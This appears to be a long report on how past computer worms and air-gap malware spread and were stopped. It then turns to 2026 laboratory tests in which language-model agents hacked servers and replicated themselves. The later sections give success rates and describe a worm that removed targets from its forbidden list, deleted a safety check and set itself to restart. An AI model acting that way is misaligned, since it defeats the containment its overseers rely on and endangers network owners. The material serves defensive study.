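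Each new copy of WannaCry tried to connect to the domain. If the connection failed, the copy encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect, but if it succeeded, the copy shut down. While the domain was unregistered, the connection always failed. Once Hutchins's server began to answer, new copies did no damage on machines that could reach it. Halstead and Righetti say this happened seven hours into the attack.

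At first it was unclear what registering the domain had done. An analyst at Cisco's Talos research group asked Hutchins for his copy of the malware and couldn't get it to do anything, although it had worked on Hutchins's system not long before. At about 6:30 p.m. an employee who had been studying the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, had just posted that it had stopped it. To settle the matter, Hutchins ran the malware with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. He then blocked the connection and ran it again, and it encrypted his test files.

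It isn't clear why the author included the check. It may have been a deliberate emergency stop, as the name "kill switch" suggests, but Hutchins came to think it was a badly designed test for whether the worm was running on an analysis system, because some of these systems answer requests for domains that don't exist. The worm could have spread without the check.

That makes the episode a poor model for stopping other worms. Hutchins warned the next day that the domain stopped only one version and that an attacker could remove the check and try again. Two days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that checked a different domain. The company registered that domain too and saw about one connection per second, but this worked only because the new version still had a check.

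The protection also failed on machines that could not reach the domain. According to Halstead and Righetti, encryption continued much more slowly, possibly because some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked the domain as malicious. Those blocks removed the protection, although blocking a domain that infected machines contact is normally good practice. On an air-gapped network, the connection would have failed every time and WannaCry would have kept encrypting.

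The kill switch came too late for hospitals already locked out of their computers. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in two regions of England that the worm had hit early in the day. But the domain gave defenders some of the information they usually get from a control server. Between 15 May and mid-September, NHS bodies identified 92 more organisations whose systems were contacting it, although some of these contacts may have come from security staff checking the domain. If the worm had made no outside contact, Hutchins could not have stopped it by registering a domain, and the NHS could not have identified these organisations from their connections to it.

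### What remained afterwards

The weaknesses behind an outbreak could remain after it ended. More than a month after the Morris worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws it exploited. GAO also described intruders using a known software flaw to break into several internet sites in the weeks after the worm. One vendor had not provided the fix, and at another site nobody had installed it.

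By 14 August 2001, owners had patched about 66% of the machines Code Red originally infected in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with non-English-speaking countries. CodeRedII was harder to clean up than Code Red because restarting a machine did not remove it. It spread without an operator, but it left a backdoor that gave outsiders full control, so any attacker could have started operating the infected machines. CodeRedII's own code shut it down on 1 October.

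Counting the leftover infections was also difficult. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten minutes. Internet providers often give a customer's machine a new address when it reconnects, so one infected machine can be counted many times. The count can also be too low, because infected machines in an office may share one address. A long-running count of infected addresses can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

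NotPetya's damage was more permanent. A Ukrainian official claimed that it had wiped 10% of the country's computers, and that half of those were beyond recovery.

### What they cost

Most published figures for the cost of worms are unreliable. Halstead and Righetti reviewed the estimates for worms before 2009 and found that none came with a method or calculation. Many came from consultancies, which may benefit from large numbers. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For the Melissa worm, one source estimated more than $1 billion in damage, while the figure in the perpetrator's plea agreement was more than $80 million.

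The $2.6 billion figure for Code Red and its later strains has the same weakness, because Moore and colleagues took it from a consultancy. Even the number of Morris worm infections is disputed. The figure of 6,000 reportedly came from assuming that the whole internet had the same infection rate as MIT, about 10%. A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses of $100,000 to $10 million.

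Halstead and Righetti's estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya is better supported. It relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared the affected companies' customers with similar businesses and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

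This total could be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales and customers may have bought later, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti checked it against a second estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack had cost 0.5% of the country's annual output. They used that claim to work out a cost per infection, adjusted it for incomes in other countries, and arrived at only $2.6 billion. They trust this figure less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police had called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

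Researchers estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, with a plausible range of $1 billion to $4 billion. The upper end assumes that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, which is probably too much because NotPetya did more damage to each machine. The lower end extrapolates from a study that found £6 million in costs at English hospitals, first to the rest of the NHS and then to the world. The researchers have little confidence in this lower figure, with good reason. When they instead assumed that the worm cost the same proportion of the world economy as of the NHS budget, two published estimates of the NHS's costs gave global totals of $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

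The $1 billion and $10 billion figures are therefore rough orders of magnitude. Halstead and Righetti also estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage in 2017, but this estimate is even less certain because it extrapolates from the same figures.

### What carries over to self-directing agents

An agent that chooses its own steps can still infect only the machines it can reach, so the measures that could have limited WannaCry would also restrict it. The National Audit Office found that NHS organisations could have protected themselves from WannaCry by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had installed the patch. Large, flat networks, in which most machines can connect to most others, helped the worm spread. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, and organisations with large Windows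 networks were among the worst affected because the worm spread through file sharing. Hospitals couldn't update the old version of Windows on some scanners themselves, but they could have isolated those scanners from the rest of the network.

Reused passwords and trusted logins would help an agent as much as they helped the Morris worm. A software patch doesn't fix them, because a system that accepts a correct password is working as intended. Defenders have to change the passwords and reduce the number of machines each account can log in to.

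Slow patching is just as relevant, since four of the five worms used a flaw that already had a patch. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts about the Windows patch on 17 March and 28 April 2017, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. Inspectors had assessed security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. An agent that could turn newly published flaws into working attacks would make such delays more dangerous.

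A single patch made a machine immune to Code Red or Slammer, but no single patch would make it immune to a worm with many ways in, like the Toronto one. Purdue faced a mild version of this problem in 1988, when closing one route left others open. But the list of routes was the same on every machine, so once the volunteers had worked it out, they could publish a complete set of patches. Responders facing an agent that varies its methods might never know whether their list was complete.

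Defenders also benefited from mistakes by the worms' writers. Code Red's first version kept trying the same addresses, the Morris worm overloaded the machines it needed, and WannaCry shut down when someone registered a domain. Halstead and Righetti expect that AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes. An agent would still make mistakes, but if its copies reasoned separately, they might not all make the same one, so defenders would be less likely to stop every copy by finding a single mistake.

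The largest uncertainty is how much detectable activity an agent would produce. Researchers who studied Slammer warned that if the worm had stopped probing after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Experts told GAO that a slightly altered Morris worm could have stayed hidden for weeks while changing information in files. An agent that picked its targets from what it found on each machine would have little reason to probe random addresses, so a network telescope might never record it.

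The Toronto worm took days to do what Slammer did in minutes, which would give human responders time to act if they noticed it. An agent that runs its model on the victim's hardware would also put a heavy load on it. On an ordinary office computer, that could make the machine much busier than it should be, the same symptom that led Berkeley's staff to the Morris worm. The extra load would be harder to notice on a server that already runs language models for its owner.

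## How attacks on air-gapped networks worked and were found

Malware on an air-gapped network has no live connection to its operator, so attacks on such networks are the closest historical precedent for malware that directs itself. Some attackers decided in advance everything the malware would do. Others used USB drives as a slow channel for exchanging data and instructions with it.

### Stuxnet

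Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked industrial equipment in Iran in 2009 and 2010. The security company Symantec concluded in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the worm was meant to reprogram programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as motors and valves.

Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that rarely have an internet connection and often have no network connection. To reach these computers, Stuxnet spread across local networks and copied itself onto USB drives, which Symantec thinks carried it the last step. Someone, perhaps an unwitting contractor, probably brought the first copies into the target organisations on a removable drive.

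Stuxnet had a control channel. Copies that could reach the internet contacted one of two control servers, which could send them new code, and copies on the same local network passed updates to one another. But the engineers' computers were unlikely to have internet access, so its developers built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm.

On each computer, the worm checked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. If it found the software, it examined the attached controller. It continued only if the controller was a certain model linked to at least 33 frequency converters made by either of two companies, one in Finland and one in Iran. Frequency converters set the speed of motors. It then monitored the motors until it had counted about 13 days of operation between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

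The worm began its sabotage only then, raising the frequency to 1,410 hertz for about 15 minutes before letting normal operation resume. About 27 days later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for about 50 minutes, then set it to 1,064 hertz. It kept alternating between these two attacks. If one infected computer was connected to several controllers, the first to finish waiting triggered the rest, so they all acted at almost the same time without a signal from outside. An engineer who checked a controller from an infected computer would not see the added code.

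Each of these decisions was a comparison with a value the attackers had chosen beforehand, which they could do because they knew the plant. Symantec thinks that they needed its design documents and a test site with the same equipment, and that development may have taken five to ten core programmers six months. A language model might let malware work out some of this once inside a plant, but the malware would have no test site there, and a wrong guess could stop the machinery and expose the attack.

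### How investigators found and traced Stuxnet

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. The earliest known sample dates from about a year earlier. The report described how the worm spread through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. Its purpose took longer to establish. Siemens said on 19 July that it was investigating, and on 6 August Symantec reported that the worm could hide code on industrial controllers. The attackers had probably completed their initial attack by the time the worm was discovered.

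Stuxnet's wide spread probably did more to expose it than misbehaving machinery, since each infection gave antivirus companies another chance to obtain a copy. Nothing in Symantec's timeline suggests that the machinery gave the worm away. The attackers had tried to limit the spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm had an expiry date in June 2012. It still infected about 100,000 computers.

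That count comes from traffic to the control servers, which Symantec began monitoring on 20 July. By 29 September, the company had recorded infected machines in more than 155 countries, with about 60% of the machines in Iran. The method could detect only machines with internet access. New infections in Iran disappeared from the data on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers, so Symantec could no longer track the outbreak in the country with the most infections.

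The worm itself contained better evidence. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the time, the computer's name and the organisation's network domain name inside the new copy. The copy also kept the entries from all earlier infections in that chain. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran*, the worm's creators could have used these entries to check whether it had reached its target.

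To see how the tracing works, suppose investigators have two copies of the worm, one listing computers A, B, C and D in that order and the other listing A, B and E. Both chains began at A and split after B. The two copies therefore record five infections, even if nobody has ever examined A, B or C.

In September 2010, Symantec had too few samples to draw conclusions from these records. By February 2011 it had pooled 3,280 different samples, some from other researchers. They contained records of about 12,000 infections, which all traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers targeted one organisation three times and another twice. At a third, the same USB drive infected three computers in one day, two of them 17 seconds apart. In the fastest case, a new version of the worm infected its first target about 12 hours after being compiled, so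 the attackers probably had a quick way in.

The reconstruction is incomplete. In most chains, each computer appears to have infected only one other, which Symantec attributes mainly to missing samples. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the infections, but that may also reflect which samples researchers obtained. Dates could be wrong where a computer's clock was wrong.

Even with these gaps, investigators could use the records to identify the first victims without data from a control server, including victims whose machines had never contacted one. But the malware kept these records only because its developers had designed it to, so investigators can't count on finding similar records in other malware.

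### Agent.BTZ

Agent.BTZ also spread on USB drives, but investigators found it through its beacon. In October 2008, an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed that software on the military's classified network was trying to contact an outside server (Nakashima, 2011, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, *Washington Post*). The malware had been circulating on the internet for months without causing alarm. Officials thought someone in Afghanistan had most likely used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine.

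Agent.BTZ needed instructions on which files to take and how to send them. Officials found no evidence that it had ever reached its controller or delivered any secrets. In *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, Shachtman (2010) noted that the classified networks were barely connected to the internet. However, data could also leave on USB drives. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020) records that the malware saved a file containing system information and activity logs to every USB drive connected to the infected system.

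The beacon also gave the NSA a way to disable the malware. The agency's team wrote a program that recognised the malware's request for instructions and replied with an order to shut down. They tried it on a server the day after briefing senior officials, and the malware there went permanently dormant.

Staff still had to do most of the work one machine at a time, isolating infected computers, cleaning them and reformatting their disks. The effort took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. Investigators also collected thousands of thumb drives, looking for the one that had started the outbreak, but eventually gave up.

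### Toolkits that use drives as couriers

The most systematic account of later attacks is *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), in which the security company ESET compared every publicly known malware toolkit for attacking air-gapped networks. ESET counted 17 over 15 years. All 17 spied on their victims, ran on Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. To infect the first isolated machine or spread from it, more than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which starts a program when someone plugs in a drive.

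Most of the toolkits first infected an internet-connected computer in the same organisation. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When the drive reached an isolated machine, the malware copied files onto it, and the connected computer later sent them to the attacker. In rarer cases there was no connected computer, and the evidence suggested that a person on site prepared the drives and collected the results.

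About half of the toolkits could only send information out of the isolated network. The part inside the network carried out tasks that the attacker could not change, such as finding and copying certain kinds of documents. These toolkits are closer to operator-free malware than the other half, which could also receive instructions on the drives. But most of those accepted only a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program from the drive.

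Researchers regularly demonstrate covert channels that use physical signals instead of drives, but ESET found no confirmed use of any such channel in a real attack. *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (SC Media, 2026) and *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) each describe one of these channels.

ESET's 2024 analysis of GoldenJackal, an espionage group, shows how the two-way exchange works. The group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. In the embassy attack, an exchange took three steps:

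1. A drive carried the malware from a connected computer to an isolated one, where it collected information about the system and saved it to the drive.
2. Someone plugged the drive into the connected computer again. The malware there sent the information to the control server, which replied with one or more programs.
3. The drive went back to the isolated computer, and the malware ran the programs.

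The operator could therefore look at the isolated computer's details before deciding what to run on it. The delay depended on how often staff carried the drive back and forth. If someone took it across every Monday and brought it back every Friday, the operator would learn about the computer on the first Friday and could act on it the following Monday. A human directing an ordinary intrusion might complete the same cycle in a minute.

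Parts of this account are inference. ESET never found out how GoldenJackal got into the first computer. It also never saw the component that copied stolen files from the isolated machine to the drive, but concluded that one must have existed.

Attackers were still using removable drives to cross air gaps in December 2025, when researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a North Korean group. The group used the drives to infect isolated machines and to carry commands and information between them. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) calls the campaign Ruby Jumper. Five of its six tools were new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

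A case in Japan's army looks less sophisticated. The army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, and six of them carried malware previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier complained about a slow computer. By then, staff had plugged the drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The article doesn't establish that any data left the network.

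| Case | What the drives carried | What led to its discovery | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | The worm, with its sabotage instructions built in | An antivirus company's analysis | About a year or more |
| Agent.BTZ | The malware in, system information out | A beacon inside a classified network | Unknown |
| GoldenJackal, embassy | Programs in, system information out | ESET's work on the group's later attack | At least two years and nine months |
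| Ruby Jumper | Commands and information both ways | Security researchers | Unknown |
| Japanese army | Malware in, nothing known to have come out | A slow computer | About 11 months |

### The attacks nobody has found

These figures cover only discovered attacks. According to ESET, several of the 17 toolkits were active for many years before anyone exposed them. Security companies learn about new malware largely from computers that run their products, and computers on isolated networks don't send them reports. The companies are therefore much more likely to find an attack that also involves a connected machine, as GoldenJackal's did, than one that stays inside the isolated network.

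Even the known cases are not fully understood. Three of the 17 toolkits appear only in leaked documents, and ESET has no samples of them from real attacks. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* discusses Ramsay, a toolkit from 2019 and 2020 that gathered documents in a hidden folder for later collection. ESET could not establish how its operators retrieved them. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version of Stuxnet that the first researchers missed in their 2010 investigation.

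ESET's definition also required a toolkit to have some way of passing information between the isolated system and the attacker. This excluded the malware most relevant to this report, such as a program that enters on a drive, damages something and never sends or receives anything else. The survey therefore can't show how common such malware is.

It is also hard to tell whether these attacks are becoming more frequent. Four of the 17 toolkits came to light in the first half of 2020, which SecurityWeek took as proof of growing interest among attackers. But researchers may have become better at recognising such toolkits.

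### Defences for isolated networks

The evidence is strongest for controlling removable drives, because every known toolkit depended on them. Turning off autorun and installing Windows updates would have blocked many of the methods ESET describes, but not those that trick a person into opening a file. Scanning is less reliable. The Japanese army required scans on receipt and during use, but the infected drives still got through. It isn't clear whether staff skipped the scans or the software didn't recognise the malware.

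The Pentagon went further and banned thumb drives from November 2008 until February 2010. New Agent.BTZ infections subsided in early 2009, but staff were cleaning machines at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the ban helped. The ban was unpopular with officers in the field, many of whom used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports.

A less drastic rule would let drives carry files into the isolated network but never back out. GoldenJackal's exchange would have failed at the second step, because information about the isolated computer could not have reached the control server. The one-way toolkits could not have delivered the data they stole. The rule would do little against sabotage like Stuxnet's, which only required getting the malware into the network.

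Application allow-listing, which lets a computer run only programs its owner has approved, would address that problem more directly. It suits industrial computers because their software rarely changes. GoldenJackal's malware ran new programs straight from the drive, and a strict list should have stopped them. But the evidence is indirect, because none of these accounts describes a victim that had such a list.

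An allowlist that accepted any properly signed program would have let some of Stuxnet's components run, because they carried valid digital signatures made with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. Malware that brings its own language model would also need a program to run the model. A strict allowlist should block that program unless the owner already uses it.

Monitoring the physical process can reveal an attack that malware hides on the computers. Stuxnet could hide its code from engineers, but it sabotaged the motors by changing their speed. It suspended the controller's normal program during each attack, so defenders could not have relied on the controller to raise an alarm. A separate speed sensor would have recorded 1,410 hertz on equipment that normally ran at no more than 1,210.

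The sensor would have needed to take readings often. Hourly readings would have had only a one-in-four chance of catching a 15-minute attack, while readings every ten minutes would have been certain to catch it. Engineers could also have read the controller's program from a clean computer, where Stuxnet's changes were visible.

Finally, defenders can check the computers and people that link the isolated network to the outside. Connected computers that exchange drives with isolated ones deserve particular attention, because security software on them can send reports and most of the known toolkits had to infect one first. ESET's first recommendation, reproduced in Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks*, is to keep email off these computers, since malicious attachments and links are a common way in. Contractors' laptops need the same checks. Symantec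 believes that Stuxnet spread beyond its original targets through their work with partner organisations, and Stuxnet samples contained the names of 1,800 different network domains.

Sensors inside the isolated network also help, as the NSA found with Agent.BTZ. GoldenJackal's malware checked for an internet connection every 15 minutes, which would produce 96 failed attempts a day on an isolated machine. These would stand out once analysts had switched off or filtered out ordinary software's update checks.

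## Laboratory tests of worms that carry a language model

Stuxnet could sabotage machinery without instructions because its developers knew the plant and had fixed every decision in advance. In 2026, three research groups tested whether a language model could make such decisions while malware was spreading. A team led from the University of Toronto released a worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. Palisade Research had models break into servers and set up working copies of a model there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how small a model and how cheap a device would be enough.

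A year earlier, Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into parts such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the parts, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. RepliBench scored each part separately, so it couldn't show whether a model would complete the whole sequence.

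### What the Toronto worm did

Guan and colleagues built their network from virtual machines: 25 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, and four that imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. One open-weight model made all the worm's decisions. The model was published in 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days, with no human instructions during that time.

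On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network. The copies attacked further machines in turn, for up to seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, and the share of all 33 machines is 70%. The 61.8% they report for copies is a share of all 33 machines.

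Most individual attacks failed. The paper's results for each machine add up to 996 attempts over the 15 runs, and 337 of them, about a third, gave the worm full control. The paper reports a higher success rate of 44%, probably because it leaves out attempts in which the worm never identified the right weakness. The worm took over one machine in all 15 attempts but failed in 53 of 54 attempts on another. It got as far as it did because different copies kept returning to the difficult machines.

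An average run therefore included about 44 failed attacks in a week, each of which could have alerted a defender. A better model would probably produce fewer failed attacks. In about two-thirds of the failures at the break-in stage, the worm chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code. This is a weakness of small models that newer ones are likely to reduce.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, using published information about the flaws. For two of the three, a single document with public instructions was enough. This is a concern for organisations that patch slowly, as the NHS did before WannaCry. But the experiment tested whether a model can apply instructions that someone else has written, which is easier than discovering a flaw.

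### What the test made easy

The network had planted weaknesses and no internal barriers. It also had no endpoint detection, antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody responded to the attacks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measured how well the worm reasoned about weaknesses, not how well it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. If only one machine in ten had a weakness, the worm would spend most of its time attacking the other nine and would fail much more often than it copied itself.

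In the main runs, the worm also did not have to install a language model on the machines it captured, which it would need to do to be self-sufficient. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put the model on a shared pool of servers and let every copy of the worm send its queries there. Five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, but the worm did not have to install a model on those either.

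In a separate test of that step, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator passwords for the five GPU machines, so it didn't have to break in. It installed the model, started it and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying only the worm's program, without the model, worked in 30 of the 32. They attribute the difference largely to the extra work of installing and configuring the software that serves the model, and expect better preparation to close much of the gap.

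The worm broke into machines using a model that the researchers supplied, and it installed the model on machines that they had already opened, but no run combined the two steps. The worm may well be able to do both in sequence, though having to capture its own GPUs would probably slow it down.

The share of machines that are suitable would also matter a great deal. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million datacentre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory to run the model. But those GPUs are unlikely to be spread evenly. A cloud provider may have thousands and a dental practice none, so the test network's share of five in 33 is high for most offices.

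### Traffic between the copies

The Toronto worm had no operator, but its copies still communicated over the network. A printer or an ordinary server cannot run the model, so a copy without a GPU is designed to get its next step by querying the model on a captured machine that has one. If that machine is overloaded or disappears, the queries go to another.

In the main runs, each copy sent all its queries to the copy that had created it, which passed them up the chain to the first infected machine. That machine sent them to the shared pool, and the answers came back down the same chain. A query from a seventh-generation copy therefore passed through six other infected machines before it reached the first.

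The pool was outside the simulated company's network. Guan and colleagues intended it to represent GPU machines that the worm had captured earlier on other networks. The worm had no operator, but in these runs it depended on this outside connection, so a sensor at the company's boundary would have recorded steady outside contact from the first machine for the whole week.

Each target required hundreds of queries, and an average run contained about 66 attempts. If each attempt took 300 queries, the first machine would have sent roughly 20,000 queries to the pool in a week, or about two a minute. Disconnecting that one machine would have left every other copy without a model to query.

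Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because its copies are independent and can switch to another source of reasoning. This is plausible once the worm has captured several GPU machines and installed the model on them, but the main runs did not test it because all reasoning came from one pool through one machine. A company that found such a worm before it had captured a suitable GPU might still be able to stop it by cutting its connection to the outside.

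The copies also shared what they learned, including passwords that the others could use to log in to machines they had not attacked before. Copies reserved targets so that two wouldn't attack the same machine, and each new copy received a list of the remaining targets. This coordination made the worm more efficient, but it also created more traffic that a sensor inside the network could record. A camera, for example, has little reason to contact a database server, and even less to exchange hundreds of messages with a workstation it has never contacted before.

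In one run, the researchers mistakenly packaged a file of administrative passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its copies, which then spread much faster. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped all the copies except one they had missed, which still had the passwords and started a second outbreak. The team excluded the run from its results, but it is the closest the study came to testing a clean-up. Changing the passwords before stopping the copies would probably have slowed the second outbreak considerably.

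### The traces it left

The prototype produced the same signs again and again. Guan and colleagues list three:

- Infected machines made contact on unusual network ports.
- The worm added its own login keys to machines, so that it could return through SSH, a standard service for remote logins.
- It tried the same usernames and passwords on one machine after another.

The worm also left its communications unencrypted and did not disguise its use of the machines' processors. The researchers had deliberately left out anything that would help it hide, so they warn that the three signs are features of their prototype and that a real attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), written by a different team, calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.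 It also notes that dividing the network, withdrawing passwords, isolating machines and patching would still block the worm's routes.

The warning applies more to some traces than to others. The port was incidental, and another worm could use a different one. The queries are harder to avoid, because a machine that cannot run the model has to get its decisions from elsewhere. The break-in attempts are also harder to avoid, at least until models make fewer mistakes.

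The worm sometimes changed its own files. The researchers had given it a list of machines it must not attack, and several times it removed its next target's address from the list. At other times it deleted a safety check that stopped new copies from starting. The actual containment was outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach it, and it held. A defender halted WannaCry by triggering an off switch in its code, but a worm of this kind may remove such a switch before a defender finds it.

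In two cases the worm set its program to restart after being stopped, without being told to. Responders therefore can't assume a machine is clean because they have stopped a suspicious program. The researchers checked every machine from outside after each run instead of relying on the worm's own records, because a copy could alter the code that produced them.

### Copies that brought their own model

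The Palisade experiment tested the step that the main Toronto runs skipped. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single instruction to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

The open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their weights, which are on their developers' servers, so they copied the weights of the largest Qwen model instead of their own. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well a strong model can install a weaker one.

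| Model making the attack | Weights it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
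| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues exclude refused runs from their headline rates, but the last column includes them. The difference is large for some models, such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused 77 of its 124 runs. Refusals offer little protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The rates that exclude refusals are therefore the better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

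The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 22% to 47%, and its apparent lead over the much larger Qwen model may be due to chance. The rise from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

Breaking in was rarely the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, mostly because it failed to move the weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 64% of its runs and produced a copy in 19%. It was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but that agent never started in half of the runs where it had gained control. Qwen3.6-27B moved the weights in 27 runs but got the model to start in only 16. An attack that fails after moving the weights leaves them on the server,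 where investigators could find them.

Copies could also make further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers saved the state of an infected server and used it to attack a second server, which worked in 9% of runs. Attacks from the second server on a third worked in 6%. If each step is independent, multiplying these two rates by the success rate of the first infection gives a chance of about one in 900 of three successful copies in a row.

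Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start, and it made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. They then stopped the experiment, with the last copy ready to continue. This proves that such a chain is possible, but not that it would happen often. If the model's 33% success rate held at every step, about one attempt in 27 would produce three copies.

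These tests simplified the break-in even more than the Toronto tests did. Each server ran one application with one flaw that was easy to exploit, and the application held the login details for the machine itself, which real applications rarely do. The researchers told the model which server to attack, so they didn't test the search for servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. They think this search would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory.

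Each running copy had its own model, so it needed nothing from the others. In this respect the worm is much closer than the Toronto worm to malware that operates without communicating. But each new copy required a very large transfer, while Slammer needed only one small packet. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, which would fill a connection of one gigabit per second for 16 minutes.

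The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers on that scale to look suspicious on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect them, along with unusual GPU activity, new programs that serve models, and scanning. They are less confident about detection in practice, because firms that develop AI move files of this size all the time. The copies also did not always use the same transfer method or set-up, so defenders couldn't rely on a single pattern. Both views can be right, since the transfer would stand out at an accountancy firm but probably not at an AI laboratory, which is more likely to have suitable GPUs.

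In some runs, the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the attacking server. Such a download crosses the network's boundary, where many organisations have better sensors than they do inside. The new copy also depends briefly on Hugging Face, which can keep records of the download.

### A model spread across television boxes

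Both of these worms needed machines with expensive processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether household devices would be enough. Anthropic's researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a small part of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

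In this part of the study, the researchers divided the model among the boxes by hand, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press. The test involved no attack or self-replication and showed only that the hardware could run the model, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes, and a group of 15 boxes would need about four and a half days for a target that required 300 such answers.

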